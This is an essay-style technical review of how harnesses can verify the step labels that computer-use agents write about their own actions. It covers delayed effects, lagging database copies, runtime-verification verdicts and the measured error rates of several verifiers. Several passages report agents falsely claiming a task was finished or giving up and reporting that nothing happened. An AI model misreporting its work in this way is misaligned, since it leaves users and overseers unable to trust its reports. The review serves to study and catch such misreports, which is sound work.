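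The rule for unchanged screens works badly when effects are delayed. Just after a click, a slow program can look the same as one that did not register the click, so the verifier may label the step "blocked" when "pending" would be right. A newly completed download also appears in the rules for both "succeeded" and "progressed", so the model has to choose between them. EchoPath's experiments measured how well it replayed tasks, but not how often these four outcomes were correct.

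When EchoPath shortens a recording, it treats a step as possibly necessary if the screen changed between that step's second screenshot and the next step's first. A label checker can compare the same two screenshots to catch late effects, without taking extra ones. If the two differ, the screen changed after the first check, so the checker should look at the label again.

### Polling, notices and later checks

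For an upload or a background job, a checker can poll, which means repeating a query until the postcondition is true or a deadline passes. *Read Boundaries in Agent Memory* (2026), a study of what agents read from a memory store around updates, sent queries 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds after an update ended and gave each query 10 seconds to finish. A checker that kept doubling the interval would send 13 queries in the first hour, compared with about 3,600 if it sent one every second. However, it would detect late effects more slowly, so an effect that arrived after 35 minutes would go unnoticed until the query at 68 minutes.

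If an effect has not appeared by the deadline but could still arrive, the label remains undecided, as it does after a lost reply, unless the claim includes the deadline.

*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways for an agent to wait for an event. Its 100 tasks run on imitations of popular websites, where emails, job adverts and share prices arrive on a schedule the agent can't see. In 20 of the tasks, the awaited event never comes, and the agent has to keep watching until the end.

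One version of the agent had a `sleep` tool, which pauses for a chosen time. The other had `wait_for`, which takes a condition and a time limit. Once a second, `wait_for` compares the text of the page with the text at the start, and it asks a language model about the condition only when something new has appeared. It also reloads the page from time to time. These are the results with GPT-5.4:

| Measure | `wait_for` | `sleep` |
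|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, 10-minute version | 75 | 68 |
| Median cost per task, 10-minute version | $0.23 | $1.17 |
| Tasks completed, 40-minute version | 69 | 56 |
| Median cost per task, 40-minute version | $0.48 | $4.65 |
| Median reaction time, 40-minute version | 55 seconds | 39 seconds |

Agents with `sleep` often paused for only 5 to 10 seconds at a time, or not at all, and called the model again after each pause. In the 40-minute version, most of their failures happened because they gave up before the event. GPT-5.4 sometimes finished by reporting that it had checked the chats and found nothing, although the task was to keep watching. A label checker makes the same mistake if it stops before the effect appears and reports "contradicted".

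However, with `wait_for`, the agent completed 50% of the tasks that required it to act while watching, compared with 60% with `sleep`. In some of these tasks, the important detail was inside a message that the agent had to open. A checker that polls a page can likewise miss an effect that appears elsewhere.

A completion notice removes the need for most polling. *TSAgent* (2026) describes an agent that runs chemistry calculations on a computing cluster. The agent submits its jobs and stops with the status "paused, waiting for jobs", and a monitor restarts it when all of them have left the queue's active states. A job can leave the queue because it failed, so the agent then reads the output. It has one status for a failed step and another for a calculation that finished normally but showed that the plan was wrong. A checker that treated every finished job as a success would support false labels.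 Notices can also get lost, so the checker should still make one query at the deadline.

When an effect takes days to appear, the checker has to look again, perhaps long after the agent's session has ended. It therefore needs to store the postcondition and the earlier snapshot, and its login must still work.

### Copies of a database that lag behind

Large services often keep several copies of a database and update them one after another. Many of these services are eventually consistent, meaning that every copy will eventually return the latest value if nobody makes further changes, but a read soon after a write may return the old one. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, point out that an agent checking its work immediately may read an outdated copy, conclude that the action failed and repeat it.

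If the checker reads the client's record one second after the address update and gets the old address, "9 Station Road", the update may have failed or this copy may be out of date, so the label is undecided. Reading "14 Mill Lane" would be much stronger evidence that the update succeeded, because a copy is unlikely to contain the new address unless someone has entered it. But the next query may reach a slower copy and return the old address, so the checker shouldn't withdraw its support for the label because of one later read. Some services let the checker request the latest value, which avoids the problem but makes the reply slower.

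Mansoor and colleagues use a verifier that returns true, false or unknown. After an unclear reply, their program waits and then runs the verifier:

- If the answer is true, it reports success.
- If the answer is false, it repeats the action with the same idempotency key.
- If the answer is unknown, it goes round again, waiting longer each time.

When the attempts run out, the program reports failure, even if the last answer was unknown. A label checker should return "undecided" in that case.

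The test ran in a simulator with Gemini Flash-Lite. At the highest fault level, the faults included delayed visibility, with a probability of 25%, and timeouts, with a probability of 35%. One task was to activate a customer's account and send a single welcome message. An agent that retried without checking produced duplicate effects in 72% of 25 runs, compared with 20% for an agent that checked first. All 25 runs of the agent that checked first counted as successful, so the success rate alone would not have revealed its duplicates.

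In a separate comparison at a medium fault level, an agent that checked but never retried produced duplicates in about 20% of runs, compared with about 28% for one that checked and retried if necessary. Mansoor and colleagues conclude that checking accounts for most of the benefit, and that every retry is another chance to duplicate an action. They acknowledge that the verifier may also read old data. Because the simulator mixed several kinds of fault, the results don't show how many errors came from lagging copies.

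### "Never" and "eventually"

The definition of eventual consistency sets no time limit. An address that is wrong after an hour may still change, so no number of past readings can prove that it never will. Computer scientists distinguish claims that something will eventually happen from claims that a finite record can refute.

In 1977, Leslie Lamport described safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, and liveness properties, which require that something good eventually does. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave liveness a formal definition. They treat an execution as an endless sequence of states, σ = s₀s₁s₂…, and a property P as the set of executions that satisfy it. With σᵢ for the first *i* states of σ, P is a safety property if

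σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an *i* such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every continuation β

or in words, every violation happens at some identifiable point, and nothing afterwards can repair it. P is a liveness property if

for every finite record α, there is a continuation β such that αβ ∈ P

or in words, whatever has happened so far, the good thing can still happen.

"Nobody deletes the reminder before Monday" is a safety property. One deletion on Friday refutes it, even if somebody creates a new reminder on Saturday. "The reminder will go off eventually" is a liveness property. It isn't refuted if the reminder doesn't go off on Monday, because the reminder might still go off on Tuesday or later.

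"Defining Liveness" proves that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "The reminder will go off, but not before Monday" combines the safety claim that no alert comes before Monday with the liveness claim that an alert eventually comes. A checker can test the two parts separately, and an alert on Saturday refutes the whole claim because it violates the safety part.

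A liveness claim, which says that something will eventually happen, can be refuted if it has a deadline. Henzinger observes in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (1992) that a promise of a response within a certain time has many characteristics of safety, because time moves forward by itself. "The reminder will go off by 09:05 on Monday" is false if 09:05 passes without an alert. To show that it is false, the record has to be complete up to 09:05, and the clocks involved have to agree closely enough.

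### Three verdicts on the Monday reminder

Runtime verification checks a running system against a formal property while the record is still growing. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, argue that two truth values are misleading here, because a property that nothing has violated yet may still fail. For a finite record *u* and a property φ, they define three values:

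- true, if every continuation of *u* satisfies φ
- false, if no continuation of *u* satisfies φ
- inconclusive, if some continuations satisfy φ and others don't

These correspond to supported, contradicted and undecided, but here a claim can remain undecided even with a perfect record of the past, because the future isn't known.

Suppose the reminder has the calendar's default time of 09:00, and a query just before the step found no such reminder. The agent makes its request at 16:48 on Wednesday. The table shows which of the three verdicts applies to label 4 and to two related claims about the alert.

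| Check | Finding | "Scheduled a reminder for Monday" | "It will go off by 09:05 on Monday" | "It will go off eventually" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One second later | No reminder in the calendar | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| One hour later | One matching reminder for 5 October | Supported | Undecided | Undecided |
| Monday 09:05, if the alert appeared | A notification at 09:00 | Supported | Supported | Supported |
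| Monday 09:05, if it didn't | A complete notification log with no alert | Supported | Contradicted | Undecided |

After one second, the calendar could be empty because the request is waiting in a queue or because the service has dropped it. If the checker finds the request in the queue, it can support "Requested a reminder" but not yet "Scheduled a reminder". If the reminder is still missing after an hour and the service has a documented limit of ten minutes, its absence contradicts the label. Without a limit, the label stays undecided until Monday at 09:00 at the latest, since a reminder created later can't be scheduled for that time.

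When the checker queries a calendar again days later, it should keep the evidence it recorded earlier. Some calendars remove reminders from the list once their time has passed, so the new query could find nothing and seem to contradict a true label.

The monitors that Bauer and colleagues build give a firm verdict as early as the record allows and never change it. They can confirm an "eventually" property but not refute it, and can refute an "always" property but not confirm it. Some properties can never get a firm verdict, such as "the backup will run again and again" with no stated interval, because after any finite record the backups could continue or stop. Bauer and colleagues call a record "ugly" once no further observation can settle the question. In a public collection of specifications, 43 of 97 usable formulas produced monitors whose only possible verdict was "inconclusive". Bauer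 and colleagues also cover a timed logic, which can express deadlines such as 09:05.

### Labels that a checker can test today

A small change of verb often determines whether a checker can test a label immediately.

| Label that a checker can test on Wednesday | Where to look | Label that needs later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Scheduled a reminder for Monday" | The calendar | "Reminded the team" |
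| "Queued the report for upload" | The job queue | "Uploaded the report" |
| "Set the invoice to go out on Friday" | The list of scheduled emails | "Sent the invoice" |
| "Created a rule to forward invoices to the accountant" | The mail settings | "Forwarded the invoices to the accountant" |

If a step on Wednesday schedules a reminder for Monday, the label "Reminded the team" is premature, and no evidence from Wednesday can support it. Even on Monday, an alert in the owner's calendar wouldn't show that the rest of the team received one. The harness should replace the label with "Scheduled a reminder" rather than leave it undecided for five days.

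The forwarding rule takes effect only when an invoice arrives, which may never happen. Alpern and Schneider call this kind of claim a "leads-to" property, in which every event of one type eventually leads to an event of another. If no invoice arrives, the absence of forwarded emails doesn't count against the rule. Once one arrives, the checker can test whether the rule forwards it within a reasonable deadline. Sending a test invoice would give an earlier answer, but it would put a false invoice in the accountant's mailbox.

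### How agents cope with late results

Several 2026 tests evaluate how agents handle delays, but they score whole tasks, and none measures the accuracy of step labels about delayed effects.

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a simulated phone whose clock keeps running while the model reasons. One task is to message some colleagues and order a cab if nobody has replied after three minutes. A program checks every action that changes the phone's state against a reference, allowing a window of time around each deadline. GPT-5 with a high reasoning setting had the best overall score, 42%, but it failed on the time-sensitive tasks, where slow reasoning can itself cause an agent to miss a deadline.

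*AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on two or three tasks at once and delayed the tools' results. While one result is pending, the model can work on another task, but it mustn't start a step that depends on the missing result. The best of 19 models, GPT-4.1, completed 38.06% of the combined tasks, although it scored 96.22 out of 100 for calling the right tools. Models commonly failed by continuing before a necessary result had returned.

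Late results can also change what an agent should do next. In *Async-RBench* (2026), a main agent receives reports from its subagents while it works. The best of nine agents scored 45.1 for its responses to these reports. Scores were lowest when a subagent failed or sent the same report twice. All nine agents completed fewer tasks when the reports arrived one by one than when they arrived together. Telling three of the agents to rebuild their plan after every report raised their response scores by only 2.6 to 3.5 points.

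Most of the models in *AsyncTool* and *Gaia2* date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Zhu and colleagues' test with "pending" replies is closer to label checking, because it depended on whether agents queried the system before moving on.

### Effects that someone later undoes

A step label can be true even if the change it describes no longer exists. Someone might recall an email before the recipient opens it, or a sync program might replace a new report with an older version. Business systems also make further changes automatically. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives the example of a request to mark an invoice as paid, where the database's reply can trigger reconciliation, retries or recovery work. Each part of the system may report success without listing all the lasting changes.

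*The End of Consensus Research?* (2026) shows how a retry can overwrite another user's newer value in Bodega, a system that keeps copies of data on several servers, because its client software gives each retry a new identifier. In the customer database, the same fault would look like this:

| Event | Address in the database |
|---|---|
| The agent's software sends "14 Mill Lane", and the reply is late | 14 Mill Lane |
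| A colleague corrects the address | 14A Mill Lane |
| The agent's software sends its request again with a new identifier | 14 Mill Lane |

A read-back just after the colleague's change would support the label "Corrected the address to 14A Mill Lane". A few seconds later, the agent's retry restores the wrong address, and another read-back would then support the agent's own label.

To handle reversals, a checker has to separate claims about past events from claims about the current state. "The agent saved the report at 16:42" remains true if the file is later deleted, but a verdict on "The report is in Documents" can become outdated. Someone who reads "Saved the September report as PDF" probably assumes both claims. The checker can show them separately, for example as "Supported at 16:43; file missing at 09:00 on Monday". The most useful times to check again are after the next sync and just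 before somebody relies on the result, such as before the owner calls the accountant.

Updating an agent's observations doesn't automatically correct the step labels based on them. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) presents Concord, a system for agents whose observations have gone out of date. Concord doesn't revise the summaries, plans or decisions already based on those observations. A step label is such a summary, so the harness has to store the evidence behind each verdict and recheck the label when that evidence changes.

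## Combining evidence into a verdict, and how often the verdict is right

A checker's records often disagree. For the label "Saved the September report as PDF", the agent might report success and the screen might show that the export dialog closed normally, while a listing of the Documents folder shows no new file. The agent's report only repeats the claim, and a dialog can close normally after a failed export, so a simple vote, which would support the label two to one, would give these two records too much weight.

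### Rules for conflicting evidence

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, describe a checker with explicit rules for such conflicts. VeriCUA starts work after an agent has finished a task and has four stages:

1. It inspects the environment, for example by listing installed programs, relevant folders and the structure of databases.
2. It turns the user's instruction into requirements and marks each one as mandatory or optional.
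3. It chooses checks for the requirements that are still open. Some look at the interface, and others run code that reads files, databases or settings without changing them.
4. It combines the findings by fixed rules.

The first stage helps VeriCUA look in the right place, since an instruction to save a note rarely mentions the folder where the program keeps its notes. VeriCUA then looks for evidence in that folder, but doesn't make the folder an extra condition for success.

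VeriCUA requires every finding to cite a check that actually ran, and its harness records what kind of evidence the check produced. Attested evidence is an observation of the state. Asserted evidence is a record of what the agent intended or claimed, so a step label is asserted evidence, however confident its wording. Asserted evidence can suggest where to look but can't confirm a requirement by itself. VeriCUA also separates persistent evidence, such as a stored file, from volatile evidence, such as the current screen.

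| Evidence about the September PDF | Kind | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's message "Report saved" | Asserted | Can't confirm the label |
| A screenshot from just before the click on "Save" | Asserted | Can't confirm the label |
| A new screenshot with the PDF open | Attested, volatile | Adds support |
| September's figures, read from the new file | Attested, persistent | Confirms the label |
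| A listing of Documents with no new PDF | Attested, persistent | Counts as one refutation |

When VeriCUA can inspect the live machine, it confirms a requirement on one persistent reading and rejects it on two refutations from separate checks. If neither happens, the requirement stays unknown. VeriCUA judges the task a success if every mandatory requirement is confirmed and a failure if any is rejected. In all other cases it abstains, which corresponds to "undecided" for a label.

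It makes sense to require more evidence to reject a step label than to confirm it. A checker is unlikely to find September's figures in a new PDF by accident, but it can easily miss the PDF by looking in the wrong folder. The second refutation should come from a different check, such as a search of the whole home folder, because listing Documents again would repeat the first mistake.

These rules can't make up for a weak requirement, such as one that checks only a file's name. They also don't identify what caused a change, so they would accept a PDF that a sync program delivered.

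Wu and colleagues use a stricter order of priority in StructAgent's completion gate, which checks every claim that a task is finished. The gate can run one of seven kinds of probe, such as searching a file or reading spreadsheet cells. The probe's result overrides the model's judgement of the screenshots unless it is inconclusive. In one task, the agent had to enter the host cities of 21 conferences in a spreadsheet. It claimed to have finished when only 8 were there, and the gate kept the task open until it found all 21.

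On 354 desktop runs, StructAgent's verifier recognised 81% of the successful ones, compared with 67% for a screenshot-only verifier. It was no better at rejecting failures. Its published scores imply that more than a quarter of the runs it accepted had failed, about the same share as for the screenshot-only verifier.

The screenshot check was right in almost a third of its disagreements with the probe that Wu and colleagues reviewed, so always trusting the probe would also be a mistake. When a file and a later screenshot conflict, it is safer to reread the file and leave the label undecided until the conflict is resolved. VeriCUA similarly abstains if one pass accepts a task and another rejects it. On a set of difficult phone tasks, adding a pass that used images helped more than repeating the same checks of stored state.

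### Error rates on whole tasks

Sun and colleagues compared VeriCUA with two simpler checkers on OSWorld's 361 desktop tasks. One was a model judge that saw the instruction and the final screenshot and gave a one-word answer. The other was a script that a model wrote for each task and ran once. The benchmark's grading program supplied the reference answers.

| Checker | Successful runs accepted (recall) | Failed runs accepted (false positives) | Runs decided |
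|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 75.0% | 27.9% | 100% |
| Generated script | 78.1% | 25.9% | 100% |
| VeriCUA | 71.3% | 13.9% | 78% |

VeriCUA accepted half as many failed runs as the model judge and only slightly fewer successful ones. Across OSWorld, a set of phone tasks and a set of tasks in scientific programs, it rejected about 80% of agents' false reports that they had finished. Access to files and databases helped mainly by letting VeriCUA decide more runs. On the phone tasks, it decided 45% of runs from the interface alone and 82% with that access, and it accepted 3 of the 41 failed runs either way.

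The reference answers contain errors too. Sun and colleagues report that about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 false positives on OSWorld were successful runs that the grading program had marked as failures. Correcting those would lower the false positive rate to about 5%. The true rate may be higher, because this correction doesn't account for failed runs that both VeriCUA and the grading program accepted.

The *Universal Verifier* works from recordings of web tasks and can't inspect the live machine. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, explain how it reaches a verdict:

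1. A model writes criteria from the task description without seeing the run. An earlier version wrote and scored the criteria in one call, and it tended to fit them to whatever the agent had done.
2. A model rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion, and the system keeps the most relevant few for each.
3. The system scores the criteria from the agent's actions and statements, then again with the screenshots, which take precedence. A difference between the two scores can expose an invented claim.
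4. Another pass looks for unrequested side effects. In one run, it found that an agent had put a car part in the shopping cart when the user only wanted to compare delivery times.

The verifier scores process and outcome separately. An agent blocked by a login page can get full marks for process and still fail on outcome, so only the outcome score matters when checking whether a claimed effect occurred.

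Rosset and colleagues compared the Universal Verifier's outcome verdicts with human judgements. On 140 runs labelled by in-house experts, the verifier accepted 1% of the failures and rejected 32% of the successes. On 106 runs labelled by outside annotators, it accepted 8% of the failures and rejected 31% of the successes. An older judge from the WebVoyager benchmark, running on the same model as the verifier, accepted 10% of the failures in the first set and 28% in the second. The Universal Verifier has no "undecided" verdict, so it marks every success it doesn't accept as a failure.

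Human judgements aren't a perfect reference either. After reading the verifier's reasons, the outside annotators changed about one in six of their outcome judgements, nearly always from success to failure. One annotator had credited an agent with listing the services at parcel collection points because the services sounded plausible, although no screenshot showed them. Some of these changes were clearly corrections, but a confident explanation may also have persuaded annotators to change judgements that were right.

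All these percentages describe whole tasks, and a task can fail even when every label in it is true. In one phone task, the user asked for one video and the agent recorded three clips. VeriCUA detected the extra clips in the phone's media store and rejected the run, but the label "Recorded a video" would still have been accurate. Labels may also be easier to confirm than tasks, because most have only one or two mandatory requirements. Sun and colleagues found that VeriCUA recognised fewer successes as the number of such requirements grew.

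### Error rates on single requirements

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on checking single labels. Its checker, Sauron, judges individual criteria such as "The stored house-fund goal is $20,000". One model searches the final state and the log, then proposes findings. A separate verifier retrieves the source that each finding cites and tests the finding against it. The verifier compares exact values directly and uses a second model for anything that needs interpretation.

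Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 2,586 criteria from 100 runs by a personal-assistant agent. People had judged about 30% of the criteria unmet. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron found 97% of these, and people agreed with 94% of its unmet verdicts. Its verdicts differed from the human judgements on 65 criteria. All but three of these differences were over how to read the criterion, so the wording of a postcondition may cause more errors than the search for evidence.

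A second test used runs with planted faults, each paired with a clean version. Sauron detected 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean runs. It did especially well on writes that had failed silently. In that group, two rival judges flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones. They could read the agent's actions in the full log but failed to compare them properly with the result.

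These results are much better than VeriCUA's, but the conditions were easier. Every run came from one agent in a simulated environment whose whole state could be inspected, unlike the accountant's mailbox. Sauron marks a criterion as unmet if it runs out of budget before reaching an answer. A label checker should return "undecided" in that case, or it will contradict true labels because checking them took too long.

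### How the base rate changes the meaning of a verdict

How likely a label marked "supported" is to be true depends on the checker's error rates and on the base rate, which here means the share of labels that were false before any check. Nobody has measured VeriCUA's error rates on step labels, so the following example uses its OSWorld error rates only as an illustration.

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 labels and 100 of them are false. With a recall of 71.3%, the checker supports about 642 of the 900 true labels. With a false positive rate of 13.9%, it also supports about 14 of the 100 false ones. If *f* is the share of false labels, *r* the recall and *q* the false positive rate, the share of supported labels that are false is

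fq / (fq + (1 − f)r)

or in words, the false labels that pass divided by all the labels that pass. The table repeats the calculation with 300 false labels and with the model judge's rates.

| False labels in 1,000 | Rates used | True labels supported | False labels supported | Share of supported labels that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | VeriCUA | 642 | 14 | 2.1% |
| 100 | Model judge | 675 | 28 | 4.0% |
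| 300 | VeriCUA | 499 | 42 | 7.7% |
| 300 | Model judge | 525 | 84 | 13.8% |

With VeriCUA's rates, about 1 in 48 supported labels is wrong in the first row and 1 in 13 in the third, even though the checker is equally accurate in both. On OSWorld, where the agent failed more than half the tasks, about 1 in 5 of the results VeriCUA accepted was wrong. A developer therefore can't tell users how much to trust a supported label without knowing how often the agent's labels are false.

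The base rate has the opposite effect on contradictions. VeriCUA's published figures imply that it rejected about 140 of the OSWorld runs, of which only about 4 had succeeded. At the same rates, a checker would contradict about 68 of the 100 false labels, but also about 22 of the 900 true ones. About a quarter of its contradictions would then be mistaken, compared with 3% on OSWorld. Four cases are too few for a precise estimate, but for any checker, the share of contradictions that are mistaken rises as false labels become rarer.

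The remaining 254 or so labels would be undecided, and about 236 of them would be true. An interface that displayed undecided labels as probable failures would mislead readers far more often than it helped them.

### Requiring a measurement before a claim

A harness can also reduce false labels by rejecting a claim of success until the agent has seen a measurement of the result. Rodrigues, Rodrigues and G (2026), in *Done Is Not Correct*, tested this rule on agents that design mechanical parts by writing code. Four models each attempted 13 tasks three times, for 156 attempts per arrangement. Rodrigues and colleagues count an attempt as a silent failure if the agent declares finished a valid part that fails at least one requirement.

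In the simplest arrangement, the agent wrote its code once and usually declared the part finished without seeing any measurements. In another, the harness built the part and returned its dimensions, volume and hole positions. If the agent wrote new code and said "DONE" in the same reply, the harness measured the new part before accepting the claim. The harness never reported whether the part met the specification, so the agent had to check that itself.

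| Arrangement | Silent failures in 156 attempts | Claims of success that were true |
|---|---|---|
| No measurements | 22 | 64% |
| Measurements, but claims allowed without them | 14 | 68% |
| Measurements required before a claim | 5 | 96% |

The middle row suggests that the rule mattered more than the measurements. Agents that could obtain measurements but didn't have to wait for them made false claims almost as often as agents that had none. The drop from 14 silent failures to 5 is only marginally significant, and for two of the four models the runs took place three months apart. The difference in claim accuracy is much clearer.

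An agent required to measure its work can still make a false claim about it. One agent noted in its final reply that a hole was only half the required length, but still declared the part finished.

The equivalent rule for step labels would have the harness print "Saved the September report as PDF" only if it has reread the folder since the agent's last action on the file. Nobody has tested this on labels, and the results may not carry over, because a mechanical part is unusually easy to measure in full. The rule does fit Dip and colleagues' finding with SilentGuard that withholding a suspect result prevents far more errors than a warning does.

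### Rewriting the label to fit the evidence

A supported label can stay as it is, a contradicted label should be corrected, and an undecided label should be replaced with a weaker claim that the evidence supports. The examples below show possible findings for the September labels.

| Original label | Finding | Verdict | Label to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Saved the September report as PDF" | A new PDF contains September's figures | Supported | "Saved the September report as PDF" |
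| "Saved the September report as PDF" | The new PDF contains August's figures | Contradicted | "Saved August's figures as 'September report.pdf'" |
| "Updated the client's address in the customer database" | The request timed out, and the checker can't reach the database | Undecided | "Requested an address change (not confirmed)" |
| "Emailed the report to the accountant" | The mail server accepted the message with the right attachment | Undecided, if "emailed" means delivered | "Sent the report to the accountant (delivery not confirmed)" |
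| "Scheduled a reminder for Monday" | The calendar replied `accepted` but doesn't list the reminder yet | Undecided | "Requested a reminder for Monday (not in the calendar yet)" |

The new wording is also a claim, so it needs evidence. "Requested an address change" is safe if the log contains the request, but "Tried to update the address" is unhelpful if readers take it to mean that the update failed.

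Evidence that an effect didn't happen rarely shows what happened instead. If two separate searches find no PDF, the checker can't determine whether the export crashed or saved the file on a network drive. A suitable label is "Export attempted; no PDF found in Documents, Downloads or Desktop". A contradicted label should also be checked again before the harness replaces it, since some contradictions will be mistaken.

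Using a fixed template to reword a label is safer than asking the agent to do it, because the agent may repeat its original claim. A template can turn a "pending" outcome, like the one in *EchoPath*, into "not confirmed yet". The verifier in *OS-Themis* also has to explain what proof is missing, and the label could include that explanation, as in "Not confirmed: the database didn't respond".

Each label should also link to the evidence behind it. Sauron gives every verdict a receipt that lists the findings used and where each came from. For the PDF, a short receipt could contain the file's path, the time of the check, the matching total of £4,275 and a link that opens the file.

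The link should lead to the record, not to a paragraph of reasoning. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of how people treat AI advice, concludes that sources make an answer easier to check, while explanations may only make it feel complete. People may not examine even good evidence. *VArify* (2026) cites a study in which experts trusted wrong answers too much when helpful-looking graphics came with them. A receipt full of charts and green ticks could have the same effect.

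### Arguments against a "verified" mark

The most serious objection to marking labels as verified is that readers may assume the check covered more than it did. Web browsers had this problem with the lock icon, which showed that the connection to a site was encrypted. According to iTnews Asia's *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status*, Google found in 2021 that only 11% of people in a study understood the icon correctly. Most phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, also displayed the icon. Google decided to replace it in Chrome with one that doesn't suggest a site is trustworthy.

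A tick next to "Saved the September report as PDF" can mislead the owner, who may assume that the checker tested the figures when it may have tested only the file's name. Some harnesses already use ticks with narrow meanings, such as the delivery tick in *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use*.

A verification mark doesn't necessarily stop people from checking. Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, studied a university course where a named tutor checked AI-written study materials before students received them with the label "AI-generated and academically verified". In interviews and feedback, 36 students described the label as a reason to use the materials, and they continued to examine them critically. This is weak support for marking step labels as verified, because the study relied on a researcher's notes of what students said and didn't measure how many errors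 they caught. A tutor who reads everything also checks much more than a program that looks for a file.

Showing the result of the check, such as "New PDF in Documents; contents not checked", is better than showing the word "verified". The interface also has to distinguish supported labels from unchecked ones. If it marked only the doubtful labels, a label whose check had never run would look as reliable as one with strong evidence.

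Another objection is that these verifiers are slow and expensive. VeriCUA used about 39,000 tokens (units of text a model processes) and 97 seconds per phone task, and Sun and colleagues consider it better suited to filtering training data than to interactive use. The Universal Verifier made 65 model calls for a typical run with 47 screenshots. Sauron cost 21 cents and took 30 seconds per run in the test with planted faults. Spending that much time and money to check each of several dozen labels would be hard to justify for routine office work.

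Much of this time is spent deciding what to check. In a VeriCUA pass of about 100 seconds, writing the checks took roughly half the time and evaluating the results about a third. The first inspection and all the reads together took less than ten seconds. A developer can avoid most of the slow work by writing a postcondition once for each tool, and listing a folder or making an exact comparison doesn't require a model.

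*Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) limits the work of verification in another way, by checking in stages. Its verifier first looks at the final screenshot and a summary of the actions. It examines the earlier steps only if the result is unclear, and queries files and settings only if the result is still unclear after that. This order is risky for step labels when the screen looks right but the stored state is wrong. If a web page displays a new address before the server has accepted it, the label would pass at the first stage and the verifier would never query the database. The effect claimed in the label should determine where the check starts. For a claim about a database, the verifier should first read back the stored value, even when the screen looks right.

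Waiting for evidence also delays a label past the time the user wanted to read it. The harness can avoid most of the wait by first showing a claim that is already true, such as "Requested an address change", and replacing it with "Updated the client's address" when the read-back arrives. The replacement should be visible, since the owner may already have acted on the earlier wording. Waiting makes more sense before a step that is hard to undo. If the agent is about to email the report, taking a few seconds to confirm that the PDF contains September's figures can prevent a mistake that correcting the label later would not fix.
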